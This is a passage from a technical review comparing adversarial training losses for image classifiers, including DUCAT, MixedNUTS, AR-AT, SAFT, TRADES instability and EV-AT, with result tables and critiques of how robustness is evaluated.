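| Liu and colleagues | High average loss under attack over all epochs | Less weight or a softer target |
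| Lee and colleagues | Frequent mistakes on the clean image | Removal or a softer label |

GAIRAT gives almost full weight to an image that the network always classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies after two PGD steps. DPLS counts the same image as easy and leaves its label unchanged. Such images are common, at least among test images. In Wang and Liu's CIFAR-10 network, about twice as many test images failed only under AutoAttack as failed when clean. Giving these images more weight would not contradict Lee and colleagues' findings.

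GAIRAT and DPLS conflict over images that the network misclassifies even when clean. GAIRAT gives these images the largest weight, while DPLS gives them the softest labels. The GAIRAT paper notes that such images could be discarded as outliers if they lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, but chooses not to consider outliers. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images have ambiguous or wrong labels, so this choice may be part of GAIRAT's problem.

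The explanations of robust overfitting also contradict each other. GAIRAT's developers attribute it to the easy images that make up most of the training set, while Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues attribute it to fitting the hard ones. The training curves fit the second explanation better, because robustness declines late in training, when networks improve rapidly on hard training images and their accuracy on easy ones hardly changes. GAIRAT's own results also fit it, since its weighting reduced overfitting even though its networks made more errors on attacked training images than PGD-AT's did.

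The results on TRADES are harder to reconcile, because robustness rose and clean accuracy fell whether hard images got more weight or less. MAIL-TRADES gives hard images more weight in the KL term, and with a WideResNet it gained 0.5 points under AutoAttack and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues gave hard images less weight in both terms of TRADES, and gained 0.8 points under A³ and lost 1.0 point of clean accuracy. Raising β in ordinary TRADES also raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy, so neither result shows that the direction of the weighting matters. A fair test would weight the same images both ways and compare each version with TRADES at the same clean accuracy.

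## Methods that keep the clean and robust tasks apart

The methods described so far mostly train one set of weights to give a clean image and its attacked copy the same answer. Some newer methods instead give attacked images their own labels, train two networks, or update only some of the weights. Their developers usually report higher clean accuracy with little or no loss of robustness. Higher clean accuracy alone doesn't show that a method is better, because a smaller β in TRADES also raises it while reducing robustness.

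### A dummy class for every class

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, proposed DUCAT, which gives the network a second acceptable answer for each image. A network for C classes gets 2C logits, and each real class k has a *dummy class* numbered k + C. If m is the number of the largest logit, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m \le C\\ m - C & \text{if } m > C\end{cases}$$

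Suppose there are three classes and the network produces these logits for a picture of a cat:

| | Cat (1) | Dog (2) | Horse (3) | Dummy cat (4) | Dummy dog (5) | Dummy horse (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Attacked image | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On the clean image, class 1 has the largest logit, so the network predicts "cat". On the attacked image, class 4 does, and 4 − 3 = 1, so the prediction is still "cat". With only the three real classes, the network would have predicted "dog".

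In training, a clean image of a cat has a target of 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dummy cat", while an attacked image of a cat has a target of 1 for "dummy cat". The 0.25 links the two classes. When Wang and colleagues removed it and treated clean and attacked images as separate classes, the network did very well under PGD-10 but collapsed under AutoAttack. DUCAT starts at epoch 105 of 130 on CIFAR-10 and adds 12.9% to the time per epoch on average. At test time, the only addition is a larger last layer.

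The motivation is that four existing training methods fail on largely the same images. They always failed on up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that requiring an attacked image to have the same label as the clean original is too strict. But the methods would also share failures if some images were hard to classify whatever their labels.

### An attacker who knows the rule

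DUCAT's reported gains depend on what the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker sees all 2C logits but does not know which dummy class belongs to which real class. They argue that the final mapping is not part of the network and that the dummy classes could come in any order.

AutoAttack therefore searches for an image on which the true class no longer has the largest logit. The attacked cat image above already meets that condition, but the prediction rule changes the answer back to "cat". An attacker who knew the rule would keep altering the image until the "dog" logit exceeded 3.0.

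Hiding the order offers little protection. Someone could attack a few pictures of cats and see which extra logit rises, and Wang and colleagues concede that repeated queries could reveal the pairing. One of their own tests also hinted at a problem. DUCAT raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT from 51.81% to 65.10% under ordinary PGD-10, but lowered it from 73.02% to 70.23% when PGD-10 aimed at a randomly chosen real class.

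Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, gave the attacker the complete rule. Their attack succeeds only if some other class beats both the true class y and its dummy, and it maximises

$$w\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\,y) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\,y+C), \qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+C})}}$$

where z̃ is the logits divided by the gap between the two largest, which guards against the scaling problem that can mislead PGD. The constant c worked best at about 2 against PGD-AT with DUCAT. For the attacked cat, w is then about 0.05, so the attack puts 95% of its effort into lowering "dummy cat".

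The table combines both papers' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The DAWA figures use 1,000 steps.

| Training | Clean, without DUCAT (%) | Clean, with DUCAT (%) | AutoAttack, without DUCAT (%) | AutoAttack, with DUCAT (%) | DAWA, with DUCAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92 | 88.81 | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| MART | 77.93 | 80.65 | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42 | 89.51 | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
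| TRADES | 79.67 | 77.74 | 47.62 | 48.17 | not reported |

Consistency-AT penalises differences between the network's outputs for attacked copies of two random variations of an image. With only three steps, DAWA did more damage to PGD-AT with DUCAT than the full AutoAttack did. A chart in the same paper gives 26.42% instead of 29.52% for this network, but the conclusion holds with either figure.

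The AutoAttack tests thus show only that DUCAT resists an attacker who doesn't account for the pairing. DUCAT adds 5.9 points to PGD-AT's clean accuracy, but against an attacker who does account for the pairing, it lowers robust accuracy by at least 17 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises from 56.56% to 70.71%, while robust accuracy falls from 25.02% to 10.55%. Lowering β in TRADES may raise clean accuracy with a smaller loss of robustness. With β = 0.4, the ResNet-18 of Zhang and colleagues had 87.91% clean accuracy and 41.50% under PGD-20, which is a weaker attack, but the robust accuracy is much higher than DUCAT's.

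### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

One can also leave two trained networks as they are and combine their answers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) do this in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. If g is the vector of probabilities from an ordinarily trained network and h the vector from a robust one, the mixture is

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

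Suppose α = 0.6 and the first of three classes is correct. The robust network gets a clean image slightly wrong, with probabilities (0.35, 0.45, 0.20), while the accurate network gets it right, with (0.95, 0.04, 0.01). The mixture gives the correct class 0.59 and its closest rival 0.29, so the accurate network corrects the mistake.

Under attack, the accurate network may put all its probability on a wrong class. This adds 1 − α to that class, so the mixture stays correct only if the robust network's lead for the correct class exceeds

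$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

or 0.67 for α = 0.6. Robust probabilities of (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) would be enough, but (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) would not, although the robust network alone would be right in both cases. The method therefore works best when the robust network is confident in its correct answers, even under attack, and hesitant in its wrong ones.

*MixedNUTS* (2024), by Bai, Zhou and colleagues, transforms the robust network's logits to widen this difference in confidence. On CIFAR-100 it raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. The attacks were adapted to the mixture, so the result doesn't depend on hiding the prediction rule, as DUCAT's does. The robust accuracy is still an upper limit. MixedNUTS needs no new training, but both networks have to run for every prediction.

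### Separate statistics and one-sided alignment

AR-AT, introduced in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024), separates only two parts of the training process and produces one ordinary network, whereas a mixture keeps two complete networks. The method starts from a loss with three terms: cross-entropy on clean images, cross-entropy on attacked images, and a penalty on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two, z and z′.

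The penalty pulls in both directions. It moves the attacked representation towards the clean one, which is useful, but it also moves the clean one towards the attacked one, which may damage it. (The KL term of TRADES has a similar effect on outputs.) AR-AT treats z as a constant, so that only the attacked side moves:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(q(z'),\,\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)$$

Here sg means that no gradient passes through z. The function q is a small extra network that predicts z from z′, which is meant to make training more stable.

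AR-AT's other change is to *batch normalisation*, a layer that centres and rescales activations using their mean and spread in the current batch. If an activation averages 1.0 on clean images and 1.4 on attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch centres it on 1.2, which suits neither. AR-AT keeps separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image during training. At test time it uses the layers for attacked images on every input, so it doesn't have to guess whether an image has been attacked, a guess that an attacker could exploit.

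Waseda and colleagues tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the gradients of the classification and alignment losses.

| Network | One-sided alignment | Separate normalisation | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | no | 82.93 | 46.50 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-18 | yes | no | 82.47 | 45.21 | 0.68 |
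| ResNet-18 | no | yes | 84.35 | 47.96 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | yes | yes | 85.51 | 49.30 | 0.59 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | no | no | 86.25 | 41.17 | 0.03 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | yes | no | 86.60 | 42.04 | 0.31 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | no | yes | 87.13 | 47.31 | 0.01 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | yes | yes | 88.27 | 47.98 | 0.23 |

Together, the two changes raise clean and robust accuracy with either network. Separate normalisation accounts for most of the added robustness in the WideResNet. On CIFAR-100, one-sided alignment matters more for clean accuracy. Adding it to a ResNet-18 that already has separate normalisation raises clean accuracy from 62.41% to 67.04% and barely changes accuracy under AutoAttack.

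The results give less support to the idea of conflicting gradients, which Waseda and colleagues cite as a reason for one-sided alignment. In the ResNet-18, the one-sided penalty on its own removed most of the conflict, but clean and robust accuracy both fell. In the WideResNet, separate normalisation raised robustness by six points even though it left the gradients almost perpendicular.

Waseda and colleagues report that AR-AT takes less computation to train than TRADES, but its large gain on the WideResNet is partly due to a weak baseline. In Wu, Xia and Wang's experiments, early-stopped PGD-AT with the same architecture reached 86.07% clean accuracy and 52.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with AR-AT's 47.98% under AutoAttack.

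### Representations that change with the input

AR-AT tries to keep an attacked image's representation close to the clean one. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, argue that the representation should be free to change, as long as the predicted label stays the same. Write H(x) for the representation at some layer and Δ for the attack's full change to the image. They want part of the change to have a proportional effect:

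$$H(x+\mu\Delta)-H(x)=\mu\,\big(H(x+\Delta)-H(x)\big), \qquad 0\le\mu\le 1$$

If the full attack lowers a feature from 2.0 to 1.0, half of it should lower the feature to 1.5. RPAT, described earlier, encourages a similar gradual change in the output.

The idea came from an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They selected the training images that an attack could break with a budget of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attack on these boundary images hardly affected the network's robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. The small effect on robustness is unsurprising if few images lie that close to the boundary, but the effect on clean accuracy is still informative.

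The resulting method, RAAT, gives boundary images a reduced, fixed budget. It also adds a penalty that uses two random variations of each image, a and b, and their attacked copies a′ and b′:

$$\ell\Big(f\big(\lambda a'+(1-\lambda)b'\big),\;\lambda f(a)+(1-\lambda)f(b)\Big)$$

The network's output on a blend of the attacked copies should match its outputs on the unattacked variations, blended in the same proportions. Finding two attacked copies takes about twice as much computation as finding one.

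This penalty fits the stated aim only loosely. With λ = 1, it pushes the network to give the same output for a′ as for a, which is the kind of constancy Wang and colleagues want to relax. A network whose representation never changes under attack also satisfies their equation, because both sides are zero. They report better trade-offs than four baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the smaller budgets or the extra image variations could produce such an improvement without better alignment.

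### Separate learners merged by weight

Generalist, which Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) extend in *Generalist++*, trains two networks of the same design, one on clean images and one on attacked ones. Each can have its own learning rate and optimiser. A third network, with weights θ_g, collects what they learn:

1. Update the robust learner's weights θ₁ on attacked images and the clean learner's weights θ₂ on clean ones.
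2. Move θ_g slightly towards a weighted average of the two:

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_2\big)$$

3. After an initial period, copy θ_g back into both learners at regular intervals.

The third step keeps the learners' weights close together. Two networks trained separately can end up with weights whose average performs badly, even if each network is good on its own. The copying starts late because poorly trained learners would make each other worse.

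Generalist needs no extra computation or memory at test time because only the merged network makes predictions. During training, the clean learner adds one ordinary update to each PGD update. This adds about 10% to training time, based on Robey's timings for a ResNet-18. Training also requires memory for three sets of weights.

Wang and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than their baselines, using only cross-entropy. But the mixing ratio γ still has to be chosen, and it determines how much weight each aim gets. At γ = 1 the clean learner would have no influence on the merged network, and at γ = 0 the robust learner would have none. The merged network is also a running average, and in an earlier comparison weight averaging alone raised both the clean and robust accuracy of early-stopped PGD-AT by about two points. Generalist should therefore be compared with PGD-AT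 that also uses weight averaging.

### Updating only some of the weights

Gowda, Zonooz and Arani's CURE (2024) restricts adversarial training to certain weights of a single network instead of training separate networks. It uses the size of the gradients to decide which weights to keep, update or revise. In the DUCAT paper's comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE has 86.76% clean and 49.69% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. These are 3.8 and 3.0 points higher than for the paper's PGD-AT network, but the CURE and PGD-AT results come from different experiments.

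*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to image transformers already trained on ImageNet. Its method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training to measure the average size of each weight's gradient. It then selects the 5% of weights within the main layers that have the largest gradients, and freezes the rest.

In a transformer with 85 million weights, the 5% with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting them to zero in an adversarially trained network lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%. But clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights do not serve robustness alone. A control experiment showed that it matters to choose the weights by their gradients on attacked images. When the 5% were chosen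 by their gradients on clean images instead, training them gave only 54.33% clean accuracy and 25.36% under PGD-20.

| Network, data and loss | Clean, all weights (%) | Clean, SAFT (%) | AutoAttack, all weights (%) | AutoAttack, SAFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 85.04 | 82.55 | 41.16 | 41.61 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 83.09 | 78.13 | 40.53 | 38.47 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 64.14 | 62.60 | 22.58 | 21.80 |
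| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 86.24 | 87.00 | 41.38 | 41.04 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, MART | 75.91 | 70.68 | 44.73 | 40.50 |

With PGD-AT on ViT-B, clean accuracy rises from 81.51% when SAFT trains 1% of the weights to 85.04% when all weights are trained, the opposite of what we would expect if freezing weights preserved clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues say that SAFT does not eliminate the trade-off. Its practical benefit is lower peak memory use, which falls from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. Training time does not change because each step still computes every gradient. SAFT also beats LoRA, a common memory-saving method that trains small added matrices. LoRA reached 79.51% clean and 38.63% AutoAttack accuracy with PGD-AT on ViT-B.

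### Gains in both accuracies and exchanges between them

The next table gives each method's change from its baseline, on CIFAR-10 unless otherwise noted. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, except that DUCAT is tested with DAWA and MixedNUTS with attacks adapted to it.

| Method | Baseline | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AT's two changes, ResNet-18 | Two-sided alignment, shared normalisation | +2.6 | +2.8 |
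| CURE, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT from another paper | +3.8 | +3.0 |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | Its robust network alone | +7.9 | −0.9 |
| DUCAT, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | +5.9 | −17.2 |
| SAFT, ViT-B | PGD-AT on all weights | −2.5 | +0.5 |

Only AR-AT and CURE improve both clean and robust accuracy. If running a second network is acceptable, MixedNUTS offers a much better trade-off between the two than DUCAT.

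The gains of AR-AT and CURE look smaller beside a stronger baseline. Self-distillation with weight averaging reached 84.06% clean and 49.82% AutoAttack accuracy at its best checkpoint, with a network almost identical to a ResNet-18. Compared with this baseline, AR-AT's network is 1.5 points more accurate on clean images and 0.5 points less robust, and CURE's is 2.7 points more accurate and 0.1 points less robust. Differences in training could explain gaps of this size.

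## Head-to-head comparisons of the losses

A gain of one or two points over a baseline means little if the two networks also differ in size or training schedule, or were tested with different attacks. Ranking the losses requires training the same network on the same data with each loss, then testing every trained network with the same attack.

### Four losses under one protocol

Wang and Liu compared PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT by training a ResNet-18 with each for 110 epochs at a batch size of 128. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. TRADES and MART both used β = 6.

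*Consistency-AT* takes two random variations of an image, a and b, such as two different crops. It attacks each one separately to get a′ and b′, and minimises

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{CE}(a',y)+\mathrm{CE}(b',y)\big] + \lambda\,D\big(p(a'),\,p(b')\big)$$

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and λ is 1 in these runs. A detail that the network memorises from one crop may be missing from the other, so the penalty should make memorisation less useful. The method needs two attacks per image, so with the same number of epochs it uses about twice as much computation as PGD-AT.

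| ResNet-18, accuracy in % | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92 | 50.61 | 46.74 | 56.56 | 28.80 | 25.02 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 51.91 | 47.62 | 55.39 | 29.36 | 24.51 |
| MART | 77.93 | 53.00 | 46.70 | 49.83 | 30.38 | 25.00 |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42 | 51.96 | 47.72 | 58.53 | 29.28 | 25.39 |

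Consistency-AT has the highest clean and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, TRADES gains 0.9 points of AutoAttack accuracy over PGD-AT and loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it is lower than PGD-AT on both measures. MART is about as robust as PGD-AT under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is five points lower on CIFAR-10 and almost seven points lower on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, all four methods score between 16.6% and 17.6% under AutoAttack, and MART is again more than six points below PGD-AT on clean images.

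Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Suppose two networks are tested on 10,000 attacked images, and exactly one of the networks is right on 1,000 of those images. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then √1,000, or about 32 images, which is 0.3 percentage points. The 0.9-point gap between TRADES and PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 is probably more than chance, but Consistency-AT's 0.1-point lead over TRADES could easily be chance.

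Wang and Liu also added the smoothness term from RPAT, their own method, to each loss. Adding it to Consistency-AT gave the best results in the CIFAR-10 experiment, with 84.12% clean and 48.98% AutoAttack accuracy. But adding it to MART lowered clean accuracy from 77.93% to 75.44%, and adding it to TRADES slightly lowered AutoAttack accuracy.

### Rankings that depend on the attack

On CIFAR-10, MART is the most robust of the four methods under PGD-20 but the least robust under AutoAttack. PGD-AT is last under PGD-20 and just ahead of MART under AutoAttack. MART's accuracy is 6.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, compared with a drop of about four points for each of the other three. MART puts extra weight on images that the network classifies badly, so it may have a mild form of the weakness that stronger attacks exposed in GAIRAT, but these runs do not test that explanation.

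The choice of attack had a much larger effect in a comparison of two margin losses by Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?* They trained a VGG-16, an older type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Both losses try to keep each image at least a set distance from the decision boundary. The simple one estimates this distance as

$$R \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

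where k is the strongest wrong class. The complex one, *DyART*, uses the FAB attack to search for the nearest point on the boundary, and calculates more accurately how the distance changes with the network's weights.

| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | APGD on cross-entropy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| Simple loss after a period of ordinary training | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
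| The same, with an exponential penalty on small margins | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The best version of the simple loss beats DyART by almost 16 points under APGD on cross-entropy, but it has practically no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues conclude that the initial period of ordinary training and the exponential penalty both improve robustness, but the AutoAttack results do not support this.

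The discrepancy probably arises because the simple loss treats the denominator of R as a constant when it updates the weights. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the denominator is 40, so the estimated distance is 0.05. Doubling all the logits doubles both numbers and leaves the distance unchanged. With the denominator fixed at 40, however, the distance appears to grow to 0.1. Training can therefore lower the loss by inflating the logits, which masks the gradient of cross-entropy without making the image safer.

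Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART is robust because of its more accurate gradients. None of their variants adds only this component to the simple loss, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the other components.

### Unstable runs of TRADES

TRADES can also produce misleadingly high robust accuracy, but only in some runs. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed. One network had 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% and 10.4%, so it looked more robust under PGD-10 but was about half as robust under AutoAttack.

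Square Attack alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%. This attack uses no gradients, so it should not do much better than PGD unless the gradients are misleading. Li and colleagues call a run unstable if its accuracy is at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable at a constant learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
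|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 prevented the instability at β = 3 and a batch size of 128, but not at β = 1. The number of classes also seems to affect stability. Only one of six CIFAR-10 runs with a batch size of 256 and β = 1 was unstable, compared with all three Tiny-ImageNet runs at β = 3.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the KL term. A network can lower this term by keeping its output steady across the perturbation budget, or by making the loss surface so rugged that the attack gets stuck.

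The training curves fit this second possibility. When one run became unstable, the gap between accuracy on clean training images and on their attacked copies suddenly narrowed. In some epochs the network even did better on the attacked copies. The gradient of the KL term spiked in the same batches, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Adding AWP, which flattens the loss with respect to the weights, did not solve the problem.

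To detect instability during training, Li and colleagues use the *first-order stationary condition* (FOSC). If g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image x′, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)^\top g$$

The first term is the most that a linear loss with gradient g could increase within the budget. The second is how much the attack's change would increase that loss. With g = (2, −1) and a budget of 0.1, the largest possible increase is 0.3. A change of (0.1, −0.1) achieves all of it, so FOSC is zero. A change of (0.1, 0.1) achieves only 0.1, so FOSC is 0.2. In that case the attack stopped although, according to the gradient, another change within the budget would raise the loss further.

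FOSC rose sharply in unstable runs even when PGD-10 accuracy barely changed. However, it is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would miss the gradient masking that very large logits cause. Comparing PGD with Square Attack can reveal both this masking and the kind FOSC detects.

Some unstable runs recovered on their own, apparently after an unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues' remedy tries to provoke such an update:

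1. After each epoch, measure FOSC on validation images.
2. If it is above a threshold, add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.
3. Never choose a checkpoint with FOSC above the threshold.

On the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this remedy raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as the 20.1% average for regular runs.

Instability makes it risky to tune TRADES with a weak attack. Li and colleagues also trained with a learning rate that fell during training, which gave these averages over three runs on CIFAR-100:

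| β | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 22.9 |
| 6 | 55.7 | 29.4 | 24.4 |

Lowering β from 6 to 1 raises clean accuracy by seven points but removes most of the robustness, as measured by AutoAttack. PGD-10 underestimates this loss at only 0.6 points.

The TRADES networks of Wang and Liu, trained with β = 6, show no sign of this problem. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 4.9 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, a drop within the range for the other three losses. However, a single value of β gives only one point on the TRADES trade-off curve. A smaller β would probably reduce TRADES's disadvantage on clean CIFAR-10 images but also lower its robustness somewhat.

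### Seeds and checkpoints

When one training run fails, the average over several runs may not show it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the AutoAttack accuracy of plain PGD-AT had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points across three seeds. ELLE, a fast method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce.

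The spread of ELLE's PGD-10 results implies that all three runs had at least about 46% accuracy under that attack. Pan and Yao also chose checkpoints by their PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, so this selection probably would not have revealed the failed run.

The ranking can also depend on which checkpoint researchers report. At the best checkpoint in the ReBAT paper's experiments, weight averaging alone matched weight averaging combined with self-distillation, but by the end of training it was 5.5 points behind. This gap matters if nobody monitors robustness during training, but much less if early stopping works well.

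### Combining two accuracies into one score

Many papers summarise a method with the mean of its clean and robust accuracy. Others use the harmonic mean, which penalises a large gap between the two:

$$\text{harmonic mean} = \frac{2ab}{a+b} = m - \frac{(a-b)^2}{4m}, \qquad m=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

The two scores can rank the same methods differently. This happened in Wang and Liu's experiments on Tiny-ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255.

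| Tiny-ImageNet, ℓ2 budget | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 59.36 | 40.90 | 50.13 | 48.43 |
| TRADES | 57.61 | 42.33 | 49.97 | 48.80 |

Compared with PGD-AT, TRADES loses 1.75 points of clean accuracy here and gains 1.43 points of robust accuracy, or about 1.2 points lost for each point gained. PGD-AT has the higher arithmetic mean, which weights the two accuracies equally. TRADES has the higher harmonic mean because, at these levels, a point of robust accuracy raises it about 2.1 times as much as a point of clean accuracy.

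Neither weighting necessarily suits a particular use. If a share q of the inputs are attacked and the rest are clean, overall accuracy is (1 − q) times clean accuracy plus q times robust accuracy. The ordinary mean is therefore the overall accuracy when half of all inputs are attacked. With Wang and Liu's CIFAR-10 results for the ℓ∞ budget, TRADES has higher overall accuracy than PGD-AT only if more than 79% of inputs are attacked. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, so TRADES could be the better choice at a much lower share if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error.

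Consistency-AT beats PGD-AT, TRADES and MART on both measures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so its first place there does not depend on the weighting.

### An evidential loss from 2026

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared losses on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, with four kinds of random image alteration during training. They also proposed a loss called *evidential adversarial training* (EV-AT). In EV-AT, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e for each class. The predicted probabilities are α/S, where α = e + 1 and S is the sum of α over all classes.

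Evidence of (8, 1, 0) gives α = (9, 2, 1) and probabilities of about 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. If every α were ten times as large, the probabilities would be the same but S would be 120 instead of 12, which the method interprets as greater certainty. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1)\big) \;+\; \beta\,D\big(\log\alpha,\,\log\alpha'\big)$$

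The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. In the second, α̃ is α without the evidence for the correct class, and Dir is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Dir(1) treats all possible probabilities as equally likely, so this term penalises evidence for wrong classes. The third term uses the modified KL divergence of Cui and colleagues to keep the clean and attacked outputs close. Applying the softmax to log α gives α/S, so EV-AT closely resembles TRADES, but with a different output layer and an extra penalty. EV-AT also uses AWP.

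The table shows averages over three seeds, with basic alterations and with cutout, which masks part of each image. IKL-AT is Cui and colleagues' own method.

| WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 | Basic, clean (%) | Basic, AutoAttack (%) | Cutout, clean (%) | Cutout, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.11 | 51.63 | 84.42 | 52.07 |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 85.28 | 53.57 | 82.65 | 52.70 |
| TRADES | 84.53 | 52.92 | 85.63 | 53.28 |
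| TRADES with AWP | 84.89 | 55.85 | 85.40 | 56.39 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04 | 56.18 | 82.67 | 55.85 |
| EV-AT | 88.16 | 55.38 | 87.37 | 56.49 |

TRADES is about one point more robust than PGD-AT, as it was in the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10. The image alterations determine which of the two has higher clean accuracy. EV-AT has the highest clean accuracy in both settings. With basic alterations, it is 3.1 points more accurate than IKL-AT on clean images but 0.8 points less robust.

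AWP accounts for a large part of EV-AT's advantage. With AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each image, removing AWP lowered EV-AT's mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy from 71.51% to 68.46%, about the same as TRADES with AWP (68.50%) and below IKL-AT (69.11%). TRADES with AWP is therefore a fairer baseline than plain TRADES, and EV-AT beats it on the same mean by 1.4 points with basic image alterations and by 1.0 with cutout.

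Removing the third term of the loss lowered the mean to 20.11%, which Sournac and colleagues take as proof that the term is essential. But a mean that low implies a clean accuracy of at most about 40%, far below what ordinary training achieves without any such term. Training evidently failed, so the test shows little about how much the term contributes when training works.

The AutoAttack accuracy of plain TRADES with AugMix varied widely between seeds, averaging 47.71% with a standard deviation of 7.76 points. This suggests two normal runs near 52% and one below 40%. The variation resembles the instability that Li and colleagues found, although the cause may be different.

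Sournac and colleagues also scored how well each network's uncertainty separates its correct answers from its mistakes, which matters if the network can decline to answer. IKL-AT had a higher mean accuracy than PGD-AT but a slightly worse uncertainty score. EV-AT was the best on both measures. These results come from EV-AT's own developers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Collected scores and leaderboards

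Many comparisons cover more methods by copying scores from other papers. Wang and Liu copied most of the scores in their larger tables, which compare an extended version of RPAT with 12 other methods, so these tables are weaker evidence than their own ResNet-18 runs.

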